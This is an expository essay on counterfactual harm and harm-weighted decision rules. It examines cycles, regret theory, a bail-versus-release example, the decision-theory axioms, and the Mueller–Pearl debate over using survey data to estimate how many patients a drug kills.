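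A doctor can avoid cycles by measuring the size of each gain and loss, as the harm-weighted scores of Richens, Beard and Thompson and of Gelman and Mikhaeil do. If B is the average gain in utility, H is the average loss and w is at least 1, the doctor switches only when expected utility rises. The proof for life and death then works for any number of outcomes.

Sawant and Stensrud conclude that the conventional notion of counterfactual harm is inadequate as a decision criterion when outcomes are not binary. Their example supports that conclusion when harm is measured by the number of people harmed, but a score that weights each person's loss by its size does not produce the cycle.

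The two versions can also give different advice. On the scale that values the six outcomes at 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, and assuming independence, switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics has an average gain of 32/12 and an average loss of 10/12, so a doctor with w = 2 switches. The doctor then keeps the strong antibiotics, because switching to weak ones has an average gain of 13/12 and an average loss of 25/12. A doctor with the same weight who only counts patients would have left the patients untreated.

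The preprint discusses whether a doctor should use the same weight w in both trials. A separate weight for each comparison could reflect that some harms are worse than others, but the doctor would then need to make the same judgements about outcomes that a utility scale requires.

### The same problem in regret theory

Economists encountered cycles like these in the 1980s, when they tried to include regret in decision theory. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, suggested that people seem to violate expected utility theory because they care about more than money. They may regret a choice if they learn that another option would have been better, and they may accept a lower financial return to avoid that regret. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year.

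Koch and colleagues use a formula of Bell's in which somebody who receives y dollars, and would have received z from the other option, gets a utility of:

y + f(y − z), where f(r) = 1 − e^(−λr)

The number λ is positive and controls how strong regret and rejoicing are. If the chosen option did better, f is positive and represents rejoicing. If it did worse, f is negative and represents regret, which is always stronger than the rejoicing over an equal difference. This is a counterfactual utility, but it has no status quo. Regret also grows much faster than the sum missed. At λ = 0.003, missing out on $1,000 produces about 19 units of regret, $3,000 about 8,100, and $4,000 about 163,000.

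The formula can account for a version of the Allais paradox. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No standard utility for money fits both choices, because the second pair of lotteries is the first with both chances divided by four, but regret can explain the difference. In the first choice, somebody who gambles has a 20% chance of ending with nothing when they could have had $3,000. At λ = 0.003, the average penalty for that risk is about 1,620 units, far more than the extra $200 in expected winnings. In the second choice, either lottery may pay nothing when the other would have paid, and the penalty for missing $4,000 is much larger than for missing $3,000, so people take the chance of the larger prize. Koch and colleagues find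 that the formula matches both choices when the lotteries are independent and λ is at least 0.003.

The same formula produces cycles. Suppose a ball drawn from an urn is equally likely to be red, white or blue, and three lotteries pay as follows:

| Ball | Lottery A | Lottery B | Lottery C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $0 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| White | $1,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Blue | $2,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

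B pays $1,000 more than A on two of the balls, but $2,000 less on the third. A person with Bell's utility prefers A to B because one large regret outweighs two small ones. For the same reason, they prefer B to C and C to A. Someone who only counted the balls on which each lottery paid more would have the opposite preferences, which also form a cycle.

Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, accepted that regret theory allows such pairwise choices and asked how people choose from more than two actions. They proposed a generalisation under which a person with cyclic pairwise preferences does not cycle endlessly and cannot be bankrupted by a money pump. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, derived a form of the theory from axioms similar to the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility, but without transitivity.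 In this form, when there are more than two options, the preference between any two depends on which others are available.

In the urn example, this removes any reason to pay for a swap. When a person can choose any of the three lotteries, choosing one may bring regret about both of the others. The lotteries are symmetrical, so each carries the same total regret.

A stricter alternative is to require that pairwise choices never form a cycle, but this rules out most of regret theory. Koch and colleagues restate a theorem from earlier work on regret, which applies to utilities that treat the two options alike. Under this theorem, pairwise choices are transitive for all lotteries, however they are correlated, only if the counterfactual part of the utility adds the same amount whichever option the person takes, and so cancels out of every choice. The theorem does not cover harm weights above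 1, because those treat the old and new options differently.

### Choosing from all three at once

Koch and colleagues give much the same answer to the tuberculosis example. Sawant and Stensrud want to find the best of three treatments but set up three separate choices, each between two treatments. If the doctor instead gives each treatment a utility that depends on all three potential outcomes, each treatment has a single expected utility, and these put the treatments in a consistent order.

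For example, the doctor could score each option by how many of the other two it beats, on average. If the outcomes are independent, leaving the patient untreated scores 1.11, strong antibiotics 1, and weak antibiotics 0.89. This ranking has no cycle for a dealer to exploit.

But if weak antibiotics had never existed, the same doctor would have preferred strong antibiotics to no treatment, by 7/12 to 5/12. Adding weak antibiotics, which the doctor ranks last, reverses the order of the other two because no treatment usually beats weak antibiotics. The doctor then chooses no treatment, and a sixth of the patients die within a year, although strong antibiotics would have saved them all.

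The doctor can avoid that result by scoring each treatment by its chance of giving the best outcome of the three. Strong antibiotics then score 30/72, no treatment 25/72 and weak antibiotics 17/72. So choosing from the full set guarantees a consistent order, but the doctor still has to decide which order is right.

Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of two options can depend on a third. In their example, one option always succeeds and another succeeds half the time. The utility gives the first option a point when a third option would have failed, and gives the second a point when that option itself succeeds. If the third option succeeds a quarter of the time, the first scores 3/4 and the second 1/2. If the third succeeds three quarters of the time, the first scores only 1/4 and ranks below the second. They add that some counterfactual utilities do not have this feature.

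A person who wants to avoid regret can defend letting a third treatment change their choice between the other two, since a longer list of options gives them more to regret. A doctor who wants to avoid harm would find this harder to defend, because a drug that nobody takes does not change what happens to any patient under the other two treatments.

A fixed default would also remove the cycle. If the doctor always compares treatments with the same baseline, each gets a single score, B − wH, so the ranking is consistent. But which treatment ranks first depends on the baseline. At w = 1 and with independent outcomes, strong antibiotics rank first if the baseline is no treatment, weak antibiotics rank first if the baseline is strong antibiotics, and no treatment ranks first if the baseline is weak antibiotics.

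Koch and colleagues also argue that even the three pairwise choices are consistent if we describe them fully. Their theory ranks each option together with the outcomes it might have had, so strong antibiotics chosen over no treatment and strong antibiotics chosen over weak ones count as different items. Described this way, the preferences are not circular. But a patient who makes the three choices in turn still pays $3, so the fuller description does not protect the patient from the dealer.

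Choosing from the full set protects against the money pump as long as the set stays the same. Suppose a dealer controls the supply of weak antibiotics for the doctor who scores treatments by how many others they beat. While weak antibiotics are available, the doctor will pay to switch from strong antibiotics to no treatment. When the dealer withdraws weak antibiotics, the doctor will pay to switch back. To block this pump, the doctor must keep counting weak antibiotics in the comparison after they are withdrawn. The version of full-set choice that Koch and colleagues recommend for this example keeps them in the comparison.

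## Bail or release: the defence that the same numbers can be reasonable elsewhere

In the two-revolver example, a decision rule avoids cycles but still gives bad advice. Koch and colleagues agree that the advice is bad there, but they argue that a utility that is absurd in one setting can be sensible in another. To show this, they use the same probabilities in a courtroom example.

At a pretrial hearing, a judge can release an arrestee or set cash bail, which may lead to detention. The outcome is whether the police arrest that person for a new crime before the trial. Under release, the status quo, 5/6 of arrestees (83%) avoid rearrest, compared with 6/7 (86%) under cash bail. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 6/42 of arrestees (14%) and causes one for 5/42 (12%). A judge with w = 2 therefore chooses release, and the police rearrest seven in every 42 people instead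 of the six they would rearrest under bail.

Koch and colleagues think a judge may reasonably care more about avoiding the harms of coercive state intervention than about preventing crime. They add that legal scholars have discussed this trade-off between liberty and public safety, and that the US Supreme Court recognised it in *United States v. Salerno*.

An earlier version of their article, which Mikhaeil quoted in *The Application Matters* in May 2026, used a physician instead of a judge. It said that a physician might reasonably put avoiding "adverse counterfactual outcomes" ahead of better expected results and so prefer standard care, in keeping with "do no harm". Mikhaeil conceded that this reveals a limit to the roulette argument, which relies on intuition, because the advice may seem absurd only because people playing Russian roulette do not have such a utility. The August version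 uses the judge to answer the roulette example, but its introduction still offers "do no harm" as a reason for such utilities, so Mikhaeil's doubts about the medical maxim still apply to that part of the case.

### Liberty as a plain cost

The courtroom also differs from the revolver game because detention is bad for an arrestee whether or not a crime follows, whereas only survival matters in the game. A judge can include this in a standard utility by giving one point for each arrestee who avoids rearrest and subtracting an amount, c, for each use of bail. Bail then scores 6/7 − c and release scores 5/6, so the judge chooses release if c is more than 1/42, meaning that the judge thinks sparing 42 people from bail matters more than preventing one rearrest.

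The cost also fits the concern for liberty better than the harm weight does. If the outcomes are independent, 30 of the 42 arrestees would avoid rearrest under either decision. Bail burdens all 30 without preventing a rearrest, yet the harm-weighted rule gives them a score of 0. It gives extra weight only to the five who would be rearrested because of bail. Such a person might lose a job while in jail and steal after getting out.

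To separate the two concerns, suppose bail never causes a rearrest. H is then 0 and B is 1/42, so the harm-weighted rule sets bail for all 42 people to prevent one rearrest, whatever w is. A judge who objects to needless detention would still want to release them.

That judge may also want to distinguish useful bail from needless bail. A counterfactual utility can do this by deducting a penalty only when somebody on bail would have avoided rearrest if released. This is true of 35 arrestees in 42, so the judge chooses release if the penalty is more than 1/35 of the value of preventing a rearrest. The calculation requires only the two rearrest rates, not H. A standard utility that gives a little more than one point for avoiding rearrest after release leads to the same decision.

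| What the judge counts | Decision if bail never causes a rearrest | Decision if outcomes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrests only | Bail | Bail |
| Rearrests, with w = 2 | Bail | Release |
| Rearrests, and a cost above 1/42 for every use of bail | Release | Release |
| Rearrests, and a penalty above 1/35 for needless bail | Release | Release |

Only the judge with a harm weight changes the decision when H changes. No plain cost can reproduce that pattern, because using an option costs the same whatever would have happened under the other. Strzalecki (2026), in *Hippocratic utility and Status Quo Bias*, makes this point about the production costs of drugs. The harm weight therefore represents a different value, that the state bears more responsibility for a crime its jail causes than for one it fails to prevent. A judge could hold that view, but an appeal to liberty does not establish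 it, and the victims of the two crimes suffer equally.

The assumption of independence is also hard to believe here. It implies that bail causes five of every six rearrests that happen under it, but people at high risk of rearrest after release are probably at higher risk on bail too. The defence does not need a figure that high, because at w = 2 the judge chooses release as long as bail causes more than one in six of those rearrests. If the share is below one in six, the same judge sets bail, and the rule no longer protects liberty as it was supposed to.

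### Which status quo deserves protection

Strzalecki, a co-author of the defence, limits its scope in the separate note on status quo bias. In the note's main example, a drug developed in 1926 saves 10% of patients and one developed in 2026 saves 20%. If the outcomes are independent, a doctor with a harm weight of 2.25 or more keeps the older drug. But if researchers had discovered the two drugs in the reverse order, the same doctor would keep the better one.

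Strzalecki finds it hard to believe that somebody who wants to do no harm would choose based on which compound came first, and concludes that the harm weight does not apply to such cases. A doctor might favour an established drug because a new one could have unknown side effects, but Strzalecki thinks the doctor should model that uncertainty explicitly. The uncertainty is a scientific reason for caution, separate from the ethical reason for a harm weight.

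This restriction rules out the revolvers, the two snakebite antidotes and, if "standard care" means an older drug, the physician in the earlier version of the joint article. The bail example still qualifies, because release is close to doing nothing, and Strzalecki allows that there is perhaps an argument for the harm weight when the status quo is no intervention.

Even then, it can be unclear what "no intervention" means. Strzalecki imagines that shops sell the old drug over the counter, so a patient the doctor doesn't treat will probably take it anyway. The doctor's choice is then almost the same as the choice between the old drug and the new one, where the harm weight seemed misplaced. Strzalecki expects even readers who like the harm weight to prescribe the new drug here, and asks them what makes this case different from one in which the untreated patient takes nothing.

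### The four axioms

Gelman and Mikhaeil also raised the formal objection that counterfactual utilities violate the axioms of classical decision theory. These axioms, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, concern preferences between prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

- **Completeness:** for any two prospects, a person prefers one to the other or is indifferent.
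- **Transitivity:** a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** a person who prefers A to B still prefers it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with the same third prospect.
- **Continuity:** if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of them is worse.

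The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine this function except for its zero point and unit.

If life and death are the only outcomes, the roulette player breaks the independence axiom. Imagine each gun as a box of 42 tickets. The six-chamber box has 35 tickets for life and seven for death, and the seven-chamber box has 36 for life and six for death. The boxes have 41 tickets in common, 35 for life and six for death, and the remaining ticket is death in the six-chamber box and life in the seven-chamber box. Since the player prefers life to death, independence requires the player to prefer the seven-chamber gun.

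Koch and colleagues apply the axioms to longer descriptions of outcomes, which record the option taken, what happened, and what would have happened under every other option. "Lived with the old gun, but would have died with the new one" is one outcome, and "lived with the new gun, but would have died with the old one" is another. The two boxes no longer share 41 tickets, so independence does not require the player to take the safer gun.

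The original theorem works for any finite set of outcomes, so it also covers these longer descriptions. Preferences therefore satisfy the four axioms exactly when they maximise the expected value of some counterfactual utility. Koch and colleagues call this an immediate application of the theorem.

Suppose two cities have the same rearrest rates. In the first, bail never causes a rearrest, and in the second, the outcomes under bail and release are independent. A judge with w = 2 sets bail in the first city and chooses release in the second. The judge appears to rank the same two prospects in opposite orders if we look only at the decisions and rearrests. But the prospects differ between the cities once their descriptions include the counterfactual outcomes, so the judge's choices don't contradict each other.

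Logically, this defence answers the charge of incoherence. The harm-weighted rule violates the axioms if prospects contain only what actually happens, but satisfies them if prospects also contain what would have happened. But the defence does not by itself stop a dealer from taking money from somebody who makes a cycle of pairwise trades, as in the tuberculosis example.

The theorem also makes a demanding assumption, that the judge can rank bail in one city against release in another. Koch and colleagues say such comparisons can arise in practice, for instance when a budget covers a policy in only one city. Without them, the utility cannot be inferred from the judge's choices, because different combinations of values and beliefs can lead to the same decisions. For example, a judge with w = 2 who thinks bail causes a rearrest for one arrestee in 42 is indifferent between bail and release,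 and so is a judge with w = 1.2 who thinks it does so for five in 42.

### A fifth axiom

A standard utility requires one more axiom, which Koch and colleagues call the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. Suppose two prospects involve the same decision for people with the same recorded characteristics, and what actually happens has the same probabilities in both. The axiom requires a person to be indifferent between them, however much they differ in what would have happened otherwise. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they maximise the expected value of a standard utility.

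The judge has a good reason to reject the fifth axiom. Two arrestees may both get bail and avoid rearrest, although only one of them would have committed a crime if released instead. The judge can reasonably think that bail served a purpose for that person and was a needless burden on the other. This view is consistent with the first four axioms, so anyone who insists on standard utilities needs an argument for the fifth.

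Philosophers have debated a similar principle. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, call it ethical actualism, the view that only what actually happens matters. They describe a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal claims to it. Most people would rather the hospital drew lots than simply gave the kidney to one of them, because the patient who dies would at least have had a chance.

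If the only outcomes are "Ann gets the kidney" and "Bob gets the kidney", expected utility cannot represent a preference for the lottery over both outcomes, because the lottery's value is the average of their values and an average cannot be higher than both. Bradley and Stefánsson solve the problem by letting the value of what happens depend on what could have happened, and conclude that rationality does not require people to maximise expected utility in the usual sense.

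The kidney example is good evidence that counterfactuals can matter morally. However, the hospital saves one patient whether or not it draws lots, so fairness there causes no extra deaths. The harm-weighted rule needs a further argument, because it can favour an option with more deaths on the basis of how those deaths come about.

### Making any choice coherent

The move to longer descriptions has a known weakness. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs an argument by the philosopher John Broome about a character called Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But if he must choose between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly.

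Maurice's preferences form a cycle, but we can sensibly explain them as transitive if we split "staying at home" into two outcomes. Staying at home after turning down Rome is the best outcome, and staying at home after turning down the mountains is the worst.

Broome's worry was that the same method works for anybody. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives the example of Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of odd feelings about how each looks beside the others. We can make his preferences transitive by treating "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes. Without a limit on such descriptions, anyone's preferences can be made transitive, so the requirement rules nothing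 out.

Koch and colleagues do not go that far. Their descriptions include only the potential outcomes, and the axioms still exclude some preferences. They use independence to criticise one form of the repair, which averages each player's chances before applying the weight. But this conflict with independence would disappear if each outcome also recorded the player's chances of survival with each gun, because a 40% chance of facing one pair of chances would no longer be the same as facing their average. Whether a utility counts as coherent therefore depends on how much detail we include, and the axioms don't determine that.

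Broome proposed to settle this by asking whether a difference between two outcomes makes it rational to prefer one of them. If it does not, we should treat them as the same outcome, or at least require the person to be indifferent between them. Cowardice passes this test if it makes staying at home worse, and the judge's distinction between useful and needless bail seems to pass as well. But a roulette player who cares only about surviving has no such reason to distinguish a death they would have avoided with the other gun from one they would have suffered with either.

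Other philosophers want a weaker test. According to Mamou, James Dreier would call Maurice's preferences rational if Maurice actually cares about the relation between mountaineering and staying at home, but not if he simply had not noticed the cycle. This test would also accept a roulette player who sincerely cared about what the other gun would have done. Mamou holds that decision theory assumes a description that already contains everything relevant to the agent, and does not address whether that description is legitimate. Filipović would avoid finer descriptions and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold in some areas of choice but not in others.

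On any of these views, we need a reason for the harm weight besides coherence. Strzalecki gives an example of a coherent preference that is plainly bad. A doctor could permanently attach the extra weight to one compound, regardless of which came first. The doctor's preferences would then be complete, transitive and free of status quo bias, but could still favour the drug that saves fewer people. Strzalecki describes this as sacrificing lives because of a chemical difference.

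### Who should choose the utility

Koch and colleagues reply that the statistician's role is to find the best decision for a given utility and measure the uncertainty, not to tell decision-makers which utility to adopt or which outcomes their preferences should cover. Those choices reflect ethical judgements, personal preferences and legal requirements.

This division of labour is sensible when the decision-maker understands the utility. But few judges who agreed that harm should count double would realise that, if H is 0, the rule sets bail for 42 people to prevent one rearrest. A statistician can point this out without imposing a value on the judge, and examples like the revolvers also show what a utility implies. Koch and colleagues also judge utilities themselves when they call the advice about the guns nonsensical and the advice about bail reasonable.

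Gelman's objection is broader. In the May 2026 blog post on the article by Koch and colleagues, he wrote that the decision-theoretic concept of regret had never made sense to him. In the post published with *Survey Statistics*, he accepted counterfactual utilities as psychology but not as a standard for what he calls institutional decision analysis.

The history of the idea gives this distinction some support. Strzalecki notes that the harm weight has the same form as loss aversion, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979 to describe biased behaviour rather than recommend it. A reader of *The Application Matters* identified the weight with what psychologists call omission bias, the tendency to treat harm from acting as worse than harm from failing to act, but added that this tendency is not universal and that some people actively oppose it. Strzalecki also reports that Scott Mueller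 and Judea Pearl, who defend counterfactual reasoning in medicine, allow an individual to use a weight above 1 but insist that a policymaker use exactly 1.

However, a psychological explanation for a preference does not make the preference wrong for an institution. A court has to justify its decisions to the people it detains, and someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released has a serious complaint against it. Gelman does not explain in his posts why an institution should ignore that complaint. A hospital might even have a practical reason to use a harm weight. Strzalecki points out that a family may find it easier to sue when a patient dies after treatment than when a patient dies without it. But the weight would then depend on the cost of a lawsuit compared with the value of a life, and patients have no reason to want their doctor to use it.

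An institution can respond to needless detention without the harm-weighted rule. A court could announce how many rearrests it would accept to spare a given number of people bail, and the public could compare that figure with the rearrest rates. If the court instead announced a harm weight of 2, nobody could check its decisions without also knowing how many rearrests bail had caused.

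## One drug, women and men: the dispute over whether medicine needs counterfactuals

Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized decision making*, show that researchers can sometimes calculate how many patients a drug has killed who would otherwise have lived, by combining a randomised trial with a survey of patients who chose for themselves whether to take it. Doctors cannot observe this number directly, just as courts cannot observe how many rearrests bail has caused.

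In their invented example, a new drug for a deadly disease raises survival by 28 percentage points in a trial, in both women and men. After the drug is approved, 70% of each sex take it, according to a market survey. The rest avoid it, perhaps because of side effects and rumours of unexpected deaths.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: survival with the drug | 48.9% | 49% |
| Trial: survival without it | 21% | 21% |
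| Survey: survival among those who took it | 27% | 70% |
| Survey: survival among those who avoided it | 70% | 70% |
| Survey: survival overall | 39.9% | 70% |

Women and men look the same in the trial, where H could be anything from 0 to 21% for either sex. The survey data narrow this to an H of 0 and a B of 27.9% for women, and an H of 21% and a B of 49% for men.

### How the survey settles H

When men choose for themselves whether to take the drug, 70% survive. When all men take it, 49% survive. Only the men who would have avoided the drug are treated differently in the two situations, so out of every 100 men, the drug must kill at least 21 who would have lived without it. It cannot kill more than 21 such men, because only 21 in 100 survive when none take it. H is therefore 21%, and adding the 28-point gain gives a B of 49%.

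A woman whom the drug saves would live with it and die without it, so in the survey she must either have taken the drug and survived or avoided it and died. Those two groups make up 18.9% and 9% of women, so B, the share of women the drug saves, is at most 27.9%. The trial found a gain of 27.9 percentage points, which equals B − H, so B must be 27.9% and H must be 0.

Jin Tian and Pearl published the general limits in 2000. If y is the survival rate when people choose for themselves, H must be at least as large as each of these numbers:

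- 0
- s0 − s1
- y − s1
- s0 − y

The survey sets limits on y. If survival is higher under free choice than when everybody takes the drug, the drug must kill some of the people who would avoid it. If survival is lower under free choice than when nobody takes the drug, it must kill some of those who choose it. These comparisons give lower limits on y, and there are matching upper limits.

The upper and lower limits rarely coincide as they do here. Mueller and Pearl call the example an extreme case "concocted" to explain the method, and they set women's survival with the drug at 48.9% instead of 49% to get exact answers.

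The calculation also assumes that the trial and the survey cover the same population, and that a drug works the same way whether a patient chooses it or a trial assigns it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely assume this, because taking part in a trial creates fears and expectations, and trials recruit patients by strict health criteria. If the men in the survey were healthier than the men in the trial, that could explain the whole difference between 70% and 49%, and the drug might kill nobody. Mueller and Pearl (2023) add in a follow-up note, *Personalized Decision Making under Concurrent-Controlled RCT Data*, that medical trials usually report only the difference between the two survival rates, which is not enough for this calculation.

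### Whether men should take the drug

The harm-weighted rule recommends the drug to women at any weight. For men, the score is 0.49 − 0.21w, so a doctor following the rule gives them the drug only if w is below 7/3, or about 2.33. The score is 0.07 at w = 2, so men still get the drug. It falls to −0.14 at w = 3, so the doctor withholds the drug and 210 men in 1,000 survive instead of 490.

Mueller and Pearl do not recommend this. They write that a woman should have no hesitation about taking the drug, but that a man "faces a decision", and they let him choose the weight. However, they conclude that survey data "may flip individual decisions from treatment to no-treatment". In this example, the data could flip the decision only for a man whose weight is above 7/3, so they treat such a weight as reasonable without arguing for it.

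Mueller and Pearl had already gone further in an April 2020 blog post on Covid-19, which appears with Pearl's *Artificial Intelligence and COVID-19* (2020). In their example, a treatment raises men's recovery rate from 37% to 57% and women's from 45% to 55%. According to an imagined survey, the treatment would save 57% of men (B) and kill 37% (H), while it would save 10% of women and kill none. Mueller and Pearl count one unit of benefit for each person saved and two units of harm for each person killed, so men score 0.57 − (2 × 0.37) = −0.17 and women score 0.10. They write that a policymaker would give women priority, and that treating men "actually yields a negative benefit on society!"

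With these figures, 100 treatments given to men produce 20 extra survivors, while 100 given to women produce 10. The post gives three reasons for giving deaths caused by treatment a weight of 2: the treatment killed someone, it was not available to a patient who would have benefited, and the decision reduced public trust. But the death itself is one life lost, which justifies a weight of 1. Every scarce treatment that saves nobody is a lost opportunity, including one given to a man who would have recovered anyway, so this is not a reason to count deaths caused by treatment more heavily. Trust might be a reason, but a hospital could also lose trust by refusing a treatment that raises recovery by 20 percentage points.

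If Mueller and Pearl now insist that policymakers use a weight of exactly 1, as Strzalecki reports, that reverses the post's verdict on men.

Their case for leaving the weight to individuals relies on another example. In a trial of a drug that relieves pain, 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may never affect survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Mueller and Pearl say that the second possibility would scare off people who don't urgently need pain relief, while people in unbearable pain might risk death for a 10% chance of recovery. But in both cases each patient's risk of death is 10% with or without the drug, so a patient who wants only to live and to be free of pain should take it. Refusing it makes sense only for a patient who already gives extra weight to a death caused by the drug.

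Mueller and Pearl give a better reason for individuals to care about the difference. If the drug saves some people and kills others, a patient may have clues about which group they belong to, such as a relative who took it and recovered. Such clues would be useless if the drug affected nobody's survival.

### What H is good for without a harm weight

By the same reasoning, H has a use that does not depend on any weight. Suppose a test identified everyone the drug would kill, and doctors withheld the drug from them. Those people would live, so survival would be s1 + H. For men, this is 49% + 21% = 70%. For women, it is 48.9%, so no test could improve on giving the drug to all of them.

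H therefore measures how much researchers could gain by learning who responds badly. Mueller and Pearl give this as a reason to look for a genetic marker or other sign in men, and point out that the 28-point average gain does not show the drug's potential. A doctor who only wants to maximise survival has as much reason to value this information as one with a harm weight.

Mueller and Pearl also argue that researchers miscalculate the number needed to treat, the average number of people a doctor must treat to prevent one death. The usual formula, 1 / (s1 − s0), gives about 3.6 for both sexes. Mueller and Pearl use 1/B, because the drug prevents a death only when the patient would otherwise have died. Their formula gives about 2.0 for men and leaves the women's figure unchanged. It fits the word "prevent" better, but it makes the drug look more efficient for men by leaving out the men it kills.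 A hospital that wants to know how many more patients will survive needs the usual formula.

### The case against counterfactuals

Dawid and Senn call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided" and argue that nobody should use it in practice. They defend the traditional approach, based on statistical decision theory, in which a doctor needs only the expected result of each option for patients like the one being treated. A man about whom the doctor knows nothing more has a 49% chance of survival with the drug and 21% without it, so under this approach he should take it. The decision does not depend on the shares of men whom the drug would save or kill.

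Sarvet and Stensrud call the position behind this interventionist. A treatment causes interventionist harm if it has a lower expected standard utility than the status quo among patients who share the features a doctor knows and can use. If the doctor knows only the patient's sex, the drug causes no interventionist harm to men, because it raises their survival. A standard utility can include the cause of death, so a doctor who holds this position can still regard some deaths as worse than others. The position also avoids the cycle among the three tuberculosis treatments.

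Sarvet and Stensrud wrote in their original article that they were not promoting either approach, but most of their arguments count against the counterfactual one. They point out that there is no direct evidence that the four kinds of people exist. Even if they do, nobody can observe which kind a patient is, so nobody can use a counterfactual utility to tell how good a decision was. A health service could not test a policy based on such a utility by counting its results. They also object that the policy would force patients to accept a metaphysical belief that nobody can confirm or refute.

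Dawid had raised the philosophical objection in earlier work. In a 2012 article with Vanessa Didelez, he compared the four kinds of people to an "imaginary can-opener". If the four kinds do not correspond to any real feature that patients have before treatment, we cannot determine which kind a patient is, and we cannot learn anything relevant about the real world by reasoning about the kinds.

These objections apply to most uses of the harm-weighted rule, but less so to the men in this example. The figure of 21% is the difference between two observable survival rates, 70% when men choose for themselves and 49% when all of them take the drug. Even if each man had only a chance of survival with or without the drug, rather than a fixed outcome, the comparison would still show that giving the drug to men who would avoid it lowers their chances. Out of every 100 men, 21 fewer would be expected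 to survive if all of them took the drug.

Another objection is that the data sometimes give only a range for H. Researchers then have to choose a decision rule, such as assuming the worst case or minimising the largest possible regret. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that these rules can lead to different decisions however many patients are studied. An interventionist who knows the two survival rates does not have to make this choice.

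### A man's choice as evidence

Mueller and Pearl replied in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* that a counterfactual approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies". They used the example of women and men to show that an interventionist would miss the danger to men. They also compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which they called "indispensable even in the analysis of real quantities".

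Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) answer in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that the comparison is unfair, because Mueller and Pearl use the survey in the counterfactual analysis but not in the interventionist one. The survey shows whether each man would choose the drug, which a doctor could find out before treating him.

Men who choose the drug and survive make up 70% × 70% = 49% of all men. When every man takes the drug, 49% of all men survive, so all the survivors must be men who would have chosen it. Similarly, men who avoid the drug and survive make up 30% × 70% = 21% of all men, which accounts for everyone who survives when no man takes it. The same calculation works for women.

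| Group | Share of that sex | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would choose it | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would avoid it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who would choose it | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would avoid it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

The drug raises survival by 70 points among men who would choose it and lowers it by 70 points among men who would avoid it. An interventionist who knows what each man would choose can therefore detect the harm and tell which men to protect. If doctors follow each man's choice, 70% of men survive. Mueller and Pearl hoped to reach that rate by finding a marker, but in their example each man's choice already is that marker.

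This also removes the conflict between the harm-weighted rule and survival. At any weight, the rule recommends the drug for men who would choose it, because H is 0 among them, and withholds it from men who would avoid it, because B is 0 among them. Only a doctor who treats all men alike has to decide whether w is above 7/3. If a regulator with w = 3 banned the drug for men because of its 21% harm rate, 21% of them would survive, compared with 70% if they were allowed to choose.

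But doctors should not always follow the patient's choice. Women who would avoid the drug are better off taking it, and giving it to all women raises their survival from 39.9% under free choice to 48.9%. In the Covid-19 example from 2020, every man in the survey dies whatever he chooses. Out of every 100 men, 60 would refuse the treatment and 40 would accept it, but it saves 57 of those who would refuse and kills 37 of those who would accept. A doctor who asked each man what he wanted and then did the opposite would save 94 in 100, compared with 57 if all the men were treated. Mueller and Pearl overlook this when they advise giving women priority.

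Such precise patterns are implausible. Sarvet and Stensrud remark that the men in the main example are "exceptionally adept" at avoiding whichever option would certainly kill them. A patient's choice may also be hard to use in practice. A man who avoids the drug because of rumours might accept it after reading about the trial, and his choice would no longer give the same information about his health. But this problem limits both analyses, because Mueller and Pearl's calculation of H relies on the same choices.

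### What the rejoinder proves

Sarvet and Stensrud prove a general result that explains the agreement in this example. With trial data alone, researchers can be certain that H is above 0 only if the treatment lowers average survival. With a trial and a survey of the same population, they can be certain of it only if the treatment lowers average survival among the people who would choose it or among those who would avoid it. An interventionist would also detect harm in either case.

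This follows because the limits that two survival rates set on H also apply within each group. If neither group's survival falls, the smallest possible H is 0 in both, so the data are consistent with a treatment that kills nobody.

Sarvet and Stensrud correctly conclude that counterfactual logic is "entirely unnecessary" for detecting harm, but a doctor with a harm weight also needs to know how large H is. Suppose a drug raised survival from 21% to 49% both among people who would choose it and among people who would avoid it. Neither analysis would detect harm, but a doctor with w = 3 would need to know whether H was below 14%. The two sides would agree about what the data prove but could still disagree about whether to give the drug.

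The rejoinder also shows that if the trial and survey together determine H exactly, survival within each group must be 0 or 100% under at least one option. Dawid and Senn call the corresponding condition for a trial alone "a most unusual state of affairs". The drug cannot harm a group in which everyone dies without it or everyone survives with it, and it cannot help a group in which everyone dies with it or everyone survives without it. So if the data determine a positive H, the drug either cannot harm a given group or cannot help it, and the harm weight makes no difference to a doctor who asks what patients would choose.

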